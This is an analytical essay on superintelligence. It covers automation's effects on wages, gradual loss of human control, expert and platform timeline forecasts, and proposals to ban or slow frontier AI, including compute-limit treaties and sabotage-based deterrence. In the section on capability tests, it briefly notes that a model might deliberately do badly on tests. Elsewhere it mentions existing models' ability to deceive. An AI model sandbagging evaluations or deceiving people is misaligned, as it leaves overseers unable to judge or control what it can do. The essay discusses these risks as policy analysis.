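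Some jobs may stay human without slowing economic growth. In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from accessory work, such as fine dining, which doesn't have to expand for the economy to grow. Growth can therefore continue if people insist on human chefs and priests, but not if they insist on human electricians. Jones and Tonetti treat every task as a bottleneck, so their model probably overstates how much a small amount of remaining human work would slow growth.

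Their simulations show how long the weak links could matter. If automation continues at its historical pace, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. A future in which machines eventually do everything looks the same for 75 years as one in which people always keep some tasks, so nobody could tell from growth figures which was coming. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. As with other formulas that reach infinity, the model stops applying before that point.

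Even in the fast case, machines' productivity relative to people's grows by only 9.5% a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The fast case may therefore be too slow for work done on computers, although the two figures measure different things and cheaper AI doesn't help with tasks that AI can't do.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) also discusses a danger of weak links, which is that AI could do great harm by breaking just one, even though it would have to improve nearly all the links in an economy to make it much richer. An AI that is superhuman at programming could help someone attack the financial system long before AI could run a kindergarten. The dangers of very capable AI could therefore arrive well before most of its economic benefits.

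### How wages can rise and then collapse

Automation can make people more valuable while they remain the bottleneck. In a restaurant with a thousand robot cooks and only one human waiter, the waiter is very valuable. The waiter loses this advantage if the displaced human cooks all retrain as waiters, or if robots learn to serve.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model both effects. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them and let machines take over harder tasks as technology improves. In their model, one unit of machinery does as much as one unit of labour at any task machines can do. The economy starts with 4.6 units of machinery for each unit of labour, and machines can do 61% of tasks. The next table follows from their equations and starting values if the amount of machinery stays the same.

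| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 119 | 83 |
| 80% | 131 | 44 |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 |

Wages collapse while people still do almost a fifth of the tasks. The turning point comes when machines can do 82% of the tasks, because machines make up 82% of the combined workforce (4.6 out of 5.6). Until then, people are scarcer in their tasks than machines are in theirs, so an extra person is worth more than an extra machine. After that, displaced workers have crowded into the remaining tasks, and an extra person is worth the same as an extra machine.

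More machinery moves the turning point. With 19 machines for every worker, wages would not reach the bottom until machines could do 95% of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation, which makes people less scarce, and investment, which makes them more scarce. Their simulations, which let investment respond, have very different endings:

- If machines take over a small, constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, wages rise forever, at about the pace of the past century.
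- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the end.
- If that takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If machines take over many tasks quickly but some hard ones remain, wages collapse early and start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

A worker who saw wages rising would struggle to tell which of these futures was under way. Employment figures may give some warning of automation, but good wages don't prove that human workers will stay scarce. The damage could also reach some groups much earlier than others. In every scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, jobs move from cognitive occupations to other kinds of work. Pay for cognitive work grows more slowly than it would have without AI and other pay grows faster, so a paralegal and a plumber could draw opposite conclusions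 from their own pay.

In Restrepo's model, people keep their jobs even after AI can do everything, because computing power is still scarce and each worker saves some of it. But no worker can earn more than the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. Wages stop rising while output keeps growing, so labour's share of income approaches zero. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios with full automation, output grows by 18% a year in the long run. At that rate, if wages stood still, labour's share would fall from half of all income to less than a tenth in ten years.

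None of this requires AI beyond human ability. Wages could collapse without superintelligence, and a superintelligence that stayed in a few data centres might not affect wages for years, or might even raise them. When Korinek and Suh let automated research speed up technological progress, wages eventually grow very fast because each hour of work produces more. When they instead add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages fall to the level of a machine's earnings again, and growth stops. They don't combine the two effects in one model, so it is unclear which would be stronger.

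### Losing control without a jump

A slow transition gives people time to correct mistakes, but only if they keep the power to do so. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control over their future through many small, sensible decisions, even if no AI seizes power or suddenly becomes far more capable.

The argument is that large institutions stay roughly in line with people's interests partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats these people badly enough risks strikes, mutinies or revolts. Culture also depends on people to produce ideas and pass them on. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions lose a practical reason to act in people's interests.

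Competition then pushes companies and governments to replace people with AI. A company that keeps human managers loses to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps human analysts falls behind its rivals. The effects can also spread between institutions. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying, and governments that live off taxes on those companies have more reason to listen to them than to voters. Each step can be reversed by itself, but by the time people want to reverse them all, they may have too little money and influence left to do it.

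Oil states are a partial precedent for people losing their economic importance. A government that gets its revenue from oil depends less on taxpayers, and political scientists have often linked oil wealth to weaker democracy. Norway, however, became rich from oil and remained democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. This suggests that the institutions people set up before they lose that importance could matter a great deal. But Norway is only one country, and its oil industry and army still need Norwegians.

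A common reply is that people don't need to work to have power. Pensioners do very little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote and own property. Shareholders control factories they have never visited. If ownership of AI were widespread and elections continued, people could live on capital income and stay in charge. This is a reasonable account of how things could go well, but pensioners rely on laws that younger people enforce, and no society has yet had its whole population in their position.

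Another reply relies on alignment. If AI systems really did what their users wanted, people could ask them to watch for a loss of control, explain it and help organise against it, so nobody would lose power without noticing. This works best for problems that come from ignorance, and less well when everyone can see the problem but nobody can safely act alone. For example, a company's obedient AI would correctly advise it that keeping human managers will put it out of business. Obedient AI could help rivals negotiate a binding agreement, but only if they wanted one. It also wouldn't help people who don't own a capable AI.

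Societies could also keep certain jobs for people. Korinek and Suh give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" can keep labour scarce and wages growing even when machines could do everything. Whether people keep control depends more on the kind of job than on the number. A million human priests would support wages but give people little say over an army of drones. A few thousand human judges and officers with real authority might give people more say. They would need to understand the cases they decided, because if a judge signs whatever the AI drafts, the AI is making the decision.

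Kulveit and colleagues' argument is more plausible as an account of how people could lose influence than as a forecast that they will lose all of it. They describe pressures that already exist, but don't estimate how strong these are compared with laws, ownership and powerful people's wish to stay in charge. The pressures could therefore leave a small group of powerful people in control long before humans lost control entirely. Most people would be powerless in either case, and neither case would require AI more capable than all of humanity.

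## When it might arrive: forecasts and their record

Any date for superintelligence combines a forecast of when AI will reach human level with a forecast of how long the step from there to superintelligence will take. Most forecasters have published only the first. Two people can both expect superintelligence in 2040 but disagree about how it will arrive. One might expect human-level AI in 2039, followed by a feedback loop that needs only another year, while the other expects human-level AI in 2028, followed by twelve years of adding and improving copies of it.

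A median forecast has an even chance of being too early or too late, and adding the medians for two steps doesn't necessarily give the median for the whole. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032, and ASI a 60% chance of following within three years. If the two are independent, the chance that both happen on time is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. ASI could also arrive by 2035 in other ways, for example if human-level AI comes in 2033 and ASI follows a year later, so its total chance is higher than 30%, but may still be below half.

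### The AI Futures Model

The model the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 covers both steps. First, AI automates coding until a company has an "Automated Coder", which means it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Next, AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's, and people stop contributing. After that, AI improves itself towards ASI. The group runs the model many times with different guesses for the uncertain numbers, and each forecaster then adjusts the results for whatever the model leaves out.

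The model also estimates when AI will be able to match or beat leading experts in nearly every kind of mental work. This is a higher bar than AGI, which only has to match a typical person. The table gives Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median forecasts for this milestone. Most come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), and the last row applies the shift of about a year and a half in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

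| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 (first half for Kokotajlo, July for Lifland) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The forecasters' earlier date of 2027 was their most likely single year. Their median was later, because AI could arrive decades after that year but not decades before it. Several newspapers reported the later dates published in January 2026 as a retreat from 2027, but this compared the old most likely year with the new median and made the delay look longer than it was. The delay came more from corrections to the group's methods than from events. For example, the earlier model had in effect assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find.

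The forecasts moved earlier again in April 2026. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, largely because the length of tasks AI could complete was growing faster than they had assumed. In August the forecasts moved slightly earlier still. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quoted Kokotajlo's new median for expert-level AI as November 2028, close to his median in April 2025.

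Task length is an awkward basis for these dates because nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's coders. In April, Kokotajlo's guess was a task that takes a person one year, while Lifland's was 125 years. AI Futures Project reports that switching from the first guess to the second delays the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. If task length kept doubling every four and a half months, a 125-fold increase would take 31 months. The difference is smaller in the model because its doublings speed up.

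In August the group added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of AI companies. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo guessed that coding was already going twice as fast as it would without AI, a gain of 1, and that this gain doubles every five months. An Automated Coder would correspond to coding 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If AI currently speeds up coding by only 4%, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest credible figure, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

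All three methods gave similar dates in the full model, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the same people guessed the inputs for all three methods and used the same model of how AI progresses. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's forecast was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

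The group also checks its dates against the AI 2027 scenario. In April 2026 it judged that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Some of the increase since April comes from grading a different set of predictions. These estimates also cover only the scenario's first year and a half, so they can't test its most contentious part, the rapid acceleration after AI takes over coding.

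These dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so they are not forecasts of what will happen if governments intervene. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. By late November 2026, it had published no newer update to its forecasts.

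Forecasts for the step to ASI are less reliable than those for coding. In December 2025, Lifland put the chance of getting from an Automated Coder to ASI within one year at 30%, and within three years at 60%. In the April 2026 model results, the step took one year with Kokotajlo's settings. It took 21 months when Lifland changed one number, the rate at which AI's research taste improves, from Kokotajlo's guess of 3.0 to his own of 2.1. Kokotajlo says he trusts the model less on this step than on the earlier ones. Halstead requires a quarter of the simulations to take at least six months to get from the Automated Coder to expert-level AI, a rule of thumb meant to correct for delays the model may leave out.

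### What experts have said about the gap

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported one of the first surveys with a direct question about how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. In 2012 and 2013, they asked experts to assume that machines could one day do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely it was that machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within 2 years of that point, and within 30. The median answers were 10% and 75%, so the typical respondent thought superintelligence would probably arrive within 30 years of human-level AI, but not within 2.

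| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |

The overall figure of 75% depends heavily on who replied. More than two fifths of the answers came from people who had chosen to attend conferences on building general AI. The most-cited researchers put the chance of superintelligence within 30 years at only 50%.

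In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a group of eminent researchers, and got more sceptical answers. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), none of those who replied expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never". Etzioni offered only these four answers, so the survey did not distinguish someone who expected it in 26 years from someone who expected it in 500.

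AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has since surveyed much larger samples of researchers. In its first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of matching them. In its 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of matching them.

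Lifland gives the same 60% chance as the survey, but within three years instead of thirty. The disagreement may be even wider, because Lifland counts from an AI that can replace coders, while the survey counts from one that can already do everything people do. But the survey's "all professions" includes physical work, which Lifland's definition of ASI does not, and the need for robots could add years to the survey's forecast.

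### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts' surveys ask about human-level AI in two ways. One is when machines without human help can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the other is when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so AI should be able to do every occupation no later than it can do every task. But in the 2016 survey, researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to do every task within 45 years, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) gives the corresponding figure for occupations as 120 years.

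The difference persisted in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Thinking about whole jobs may remind people of duties they forget when they think about tasks. It may also make them consider customers and laws, although the question is only about what machines could do. Either way, the researchers as a group had no settled date, since their two answers were 69 years apart, more than the difference between most rival forecasts.

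The dates for tasks have also changed considerably from survey to survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which researchers who had answered in 2016 moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined date in AI Impacts' surveys moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Such a large change after one year of rapid progress suggests that the earlier answers had little evidence behind them.

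Forecasting platforms give earlier dates. On Metaculus, where people compete to make accurate predictions, the median for AGI was February 2033 on 4 September 2026, according to another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog. The question is when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. To qualify, the system must pass for a person during two hours of questioning by judges trying to identify the AI, and must assemble a model car. An AI that could do all of a company's research but couldn't control a robot would not count, so someone who expects AI research to be automated in 2029 could reasonably answer 2033.

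The newest expert panel forecasts narrower abilities, which leave less room for interpretation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predicting events) by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. The superforecasters' earlier date is some evidence against the idea that only AI insiders expect rapid progress.

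Even this panel's first report misworded a forecast. It gave a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030, but the panelists had estimated what share of their fellow panelists would later say that the rapid scenario fitted best. Someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario would give the same answer as someone who saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and a 77% chance that no one would. The institute corrected its report after a critic pointed this out in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

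### Clark's date and Musk's two dates

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that by the end of 2028 people would probably be able to tell an AI "Make a better version of yourself" and it would do so without help. He put the chance at 60% or more. Kokotajlo's forecast is similar. In an August 2026 interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, his median for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

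Clark's forecast is about when an AI will train a better successor. It would come true even if the AI spent a year and a billion dollars on a slight improvement, and each later generation took longer than the last. So Clark could be right about 2028 even if ASI is still decades away. His company benefits if investors believe him, but he also sees unpublished evidence about how much of the research AI already does.

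In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and that it would probably exceed all humans within five years, or by 2029. By the end of 2025, no AI was better than every person at all kinds of thinking, so the first guess was wrong on any ordinary reading. In July 2026, 27 months after making these forecasts, Musk again said that AI exceeding the sum of human intelligence was about five years away, which would now be around 2031.

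Müller and Bostrom note that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. Musk's follow the same pattern with a shorter gap. Kokotajlo's dates have slipped more slowly. Between December 2022 and August 2026, his median forecast for expert-level AI moved from about mid-2027 to November 2028, or roughly four months per year. At that rate, the current date will eventually catch up with the forecast, which could never happen if the forecast slipped by a year every year.

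### Forecasts that can already be scored

The best-documented test of short-range forecasts comes from a survey in which 421 people, mostly followers of the newsletter AI Digest, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with what happened.

| Question | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
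| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

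The forecasters did well on most benchmarks and worse on how AI would affect the world. They predicted about half the actual revenue, partly because their starting figure was out of date, and about three times as much public concern as there was. Half of the forecasters thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts were about as accurate as those of people who expected this later, so accuracy over one year couldn't show whose long-range date to trust. One person may expect slow progress on benchmarks, while another may expect fast progress but doubt that it leads to AI that can do whole jobs.

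Expert panels have recently underestimated how soon AI would gain specific abilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. However, the problems change over time, and a later set may be harder.

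Experts also disagreed widely about mathematics. In a 2025 survey cited by *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the 81% forecast scores 0.04 and the 30% forecast scores 0.49. The optimists did better on this one question, but it doesn't test whether they would also be right about medicine or office work.

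Long-range forecasts have a mixed record. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists. Most of those who gave a date for adult human-level intelligence thought it was at least 50 years away, and they were right to expect a long wait. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrongly predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. The fellows Etzioni polled were right that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years. Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg has given it an even chance by 2028 since 2001. Both dates seemed eccentric at first and seem fairly ordinary now, but it is too early to know whether either is right.

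AI 2027, by contrast, predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. If experts often expect AI to pass particular tests later than it does, and AI 2027, the best-known fast scenario, is somewhat too early, then a date between their forecasts is a reasonable guess for when AI will reach human level. Forecasts of how long it will then take to reach ASI have no track record, because nobody can score them until that period begins.

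### Almost no dates for a system beyond all of humanity

Even the highest thresholds in the surveys and the AI Futures Model compare AI with individual people. A thousand copies of a system that meets such a threshold might outdo every research institute in the world and still do less thinking in total than eight billion people. A forecaster estimating when AI might surpass humanity as a whole would have to add a third interval, for the time it takes to get there from ASI.

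Kurzweil, like Musk, is one of the few people who have given a date. In a 2005 book, he predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of the book. He expected that by 2045 $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains have together, and that the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times as much money. The factor of a billion is therefore a forecast of hardware, and Kurzweil assumed that software would turn the hardware into intelligence.

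People could check a forecast like Kurzweil's in 2045 by counting chips, but to check Musk's in 2031 they would first have to define the sum of human intelligence. A better question would name a kind of work and a unit. For example, in what year will AI first prove more new theorems than all living people combined, counting only those that mathematicians consider worth publishing? Forecasters could answer that question now, and most years would bring some evidence about who was right.

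## Proposals to ban or slow the step beyond human level

More than 50,000 people have signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The statement calls for governments to prohibit companies from building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that they can do so "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. It does not reject AI in general, and a note below it says that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity".

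The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, launched the statement on 22 October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists backers who agree on little else, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama. They could agree partly because the statement is only one sentence long. It has no legal force and does not specify who would enforce the ban or how to recognise a superintelligence in advance.

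### Why accept AI at work but not the next step

People can usually recover from mistakes with workplace AI, though sometimes only after great losses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty written for MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They warn that rapid automation could destabilise economies and that governments could use AI for oppression, but they think humanity would probably survive both. They want to halt AI before it can permanently disempower people, because nobody could undo that.

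They add that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that Manhattan Project scientists had a similar worry, that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million. A 10% risk is over 30,000 times as high. However, the bomb's risk was calculated from physics, while the 10% summarizes opinions that differ enormously.

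Stopping AI from becoming more capable would not stop it from replacing workers. Anthropic expects major changes even if models never improve again, because most organisations have barely begun to use existing ones. Someone who wants cheaper legal advice and better software could therefore support a halt and still get much of both.

In practice, it is harder to separate superintelligence from AI that replaces workers. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, well short of superintelligence. A system with the planning skills to automate that research could probably also do a good deal of ordinary office work, so a ban early enough to be safe would also prevent some useful AI workers.

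### What the main proposals would do

Scher and colleagues' draft is the most detailed of these plans. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. It would limit the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that anyone may use to train a model:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors must approve each run in person, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
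- Below 10^22, anyone may train without asking.

A treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would halt work toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them to declared sites within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this would affect few private individuals. Countries could keep running existing models and making chips under inspection, which gives them a reason to join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist and suggest starting with smaller steps to build trust.

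A US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026 would go further in some ways. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump is also against such limits, and that same week he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

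Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and they would need to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. No system yet exists to verify this, so the offer does not oblige Anthropic to slow down now. The company has promised to help develop such systems. It thinks stopping alone would be much less useful because it would mainly change who is in the lead.

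On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

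Burnham is asking for supervision, which is much less than a ban, but the first principle could amount to one. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute warned that today's safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. If that is still true when a company is ready to build a superintelligence, a government that took the principle seriously would have to forbid the project.

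### A legal line for a system nobody has seen

A ban has to specify where companies must stop. Scher and colleagues' draft defines ASI as AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No court could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft adds a presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build ASI. In practice, enforcement would depend almost entirely on those numerical limits.

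*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, sets a much lower threshold for superintelligence. It covers AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is closer to AGI than to ASI, and a prosecutor could argue that some models on sale in 2026 already qualify. The bill also bans AI with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, which existing models have. A definition this broad is unlikely to miss a superintelligence, but officials would have to decide which of the many covered products they meant to ban.

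The more precise definitions are no easier to enforce. No court could run DeepMind's comparison with tens of thousands of experts. Lawmakers therefore need a substitute that someone can measure sooner. The main candidates are the computing power used in training, how much AI research is done by AI, and performance on tests.

### Why a fixed compute limit wears out

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They instead propose limiting the amount of computing used in training, which developers can estimate in advance and inspectors can check against the number of chips and how long they run. Arms treaties have used similar limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a limit that is easier to enforce than a ban on "very destructive" bombs.

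Unlike a limit in kilotons, a limit on computing becomes less effective over time, because the same amount of computing produces a better model every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 (3^5) in five years. The table shows how this would affect their limit of 10^24 FLOP. The last column assumes that 16 H100s, the most that anyone could own without inspection, run at full speed. Training often runs at about half that speed, which would double the times.

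| Years of progress at 3× a year | Computing for a result that first took 10^24 FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

After a little over four years, the same result would take less than 10^22 FLOP, so a developer could produce it without telling anyone. After five years, a developer who used the full 10^24 FLOP would get a model that would have taken 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

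Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Inspectors might not learn of the next such idea in time.

The coalition could keep lowering the limit. Under the draft, the coalition's director could lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to it. To keep up with threefold annual progress, the two countries would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year, and either could refuse.

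The threefold yearly reduction in the computing needed comes from a period when thousands of researchers could work and publish freely, and a ban would presumably slow it. At 1.3 times a year, five years of progress would reduce the computing needed by a factor of less than 4, and the original limit would still restrict development. A compute limit can therefore remain effective only if something else slows the research.

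It also doesn't limit how many copies of a model a company can run. If enough human-level systems working together would amount to superintelligence, as the build-up view holds, a company could reach it by running many copies of models it had already trained.

### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as diagnosing diseases, could continue. They call research bans "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because AI improves through better algorithms as well as more computing power.

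Enforcement of the proposed ban would rely largely on information from people. The proposal estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these researchers, keep track of their jobs, reward whistleblowers and place auditors in some organisations. This seems feasible when humans do the research, but it works less well when AI does, because a secret project then needs only a few people, leaving fewer who could reveal it.

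Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by itself. That has become harder to say since AI began to speed up research at Anthropic. A treaty signed now would probably have to control how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones, and Scher and colleagues expected controls on use to be much more intrusive. Training needs far faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could prevent training by allowing only slow cables. But slow cables could not stop an AI from improving a training algorithm while still letting it fix a customer's software.

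A narrower rule would ban only the closed loop, in which AI develops its successor without people. Narayanan thinks this is a better target for regulation than computing power, and Burnham calls it a tipping point. The rule would address the fast feedback loop directly and leave ordinary uses of AI alone. But a company could have one employee approve every decision and truthfully say that people were still involved. To prevent this, the law would have to require employees to understand what they approve, and a company whose AI produces code faster than people can review it would have a strong reason to pretend that they do.

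### Tests of what a system can do

Limits based on tests of what a model can do most closely match the dangers people fear. A model that can design a biological weapon is dangerous however little computing power its developer used, so a limit based on tests would still work as algorithms improved.

A developer can only test a model once it exists, so by the time the model is found to be dangerous, someone may already be able to steal or copy it. Scher and colleagues' draft partly deals with this by letting inspectors examine unfinished models and pause their training. That helps if abilities emerge gradually, but less if they appear suddenly or if the model deliberately does badly on tests. A test can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one, because the testers may not know how to bring it out.

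Hendrycks and colleagues raise a political problem with an agreement between countries to stop once a model becomes very good at hacking. The countries' armed forces want that ability, so the test result meant to trigger a pause would also show governments that they have something valuable.

Computing power is probably the best basis for deciding whom to inspect, because inspectors can check it before training starts. Tests are better for deciding what a developer may do with the model. If the fast feedback loop is possible, neither can replace a limit on automated research, which is the hardest of the three to enforce.

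### Sabotage in place of a treaty

"Superintelligence Strategy" is a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They expect a voluntary halt to fail because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, so they propose deterrence instead. A country that fears a rival's superintelligence, whether or not the rival keeps control of it, can threaten to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

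The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what a rival was building. Hackers or insiders might then quietly corrupt the training so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, the country could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb the data centre itself. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, because data centres above ground can't be defended from hypersonic missiles and those deep underground would take three to five times as long to build. To keep it stable, they want countries to say in advance what would provoke each kind of attack, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

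An advantage of deterrence is that it requires no trust, but it needs a legal line as much as a treaty does, or at least a shared idea of one. A superintelligence project may look just like a company serving its customers, with the same chips in the same building. If the fast view is right, a rival might have a few months to notice the difference and decide whether to attack. It could start a war over an ordinary commercial product if it acted on suspicion, but proof could come too late for it to stop a real superintelligence project.

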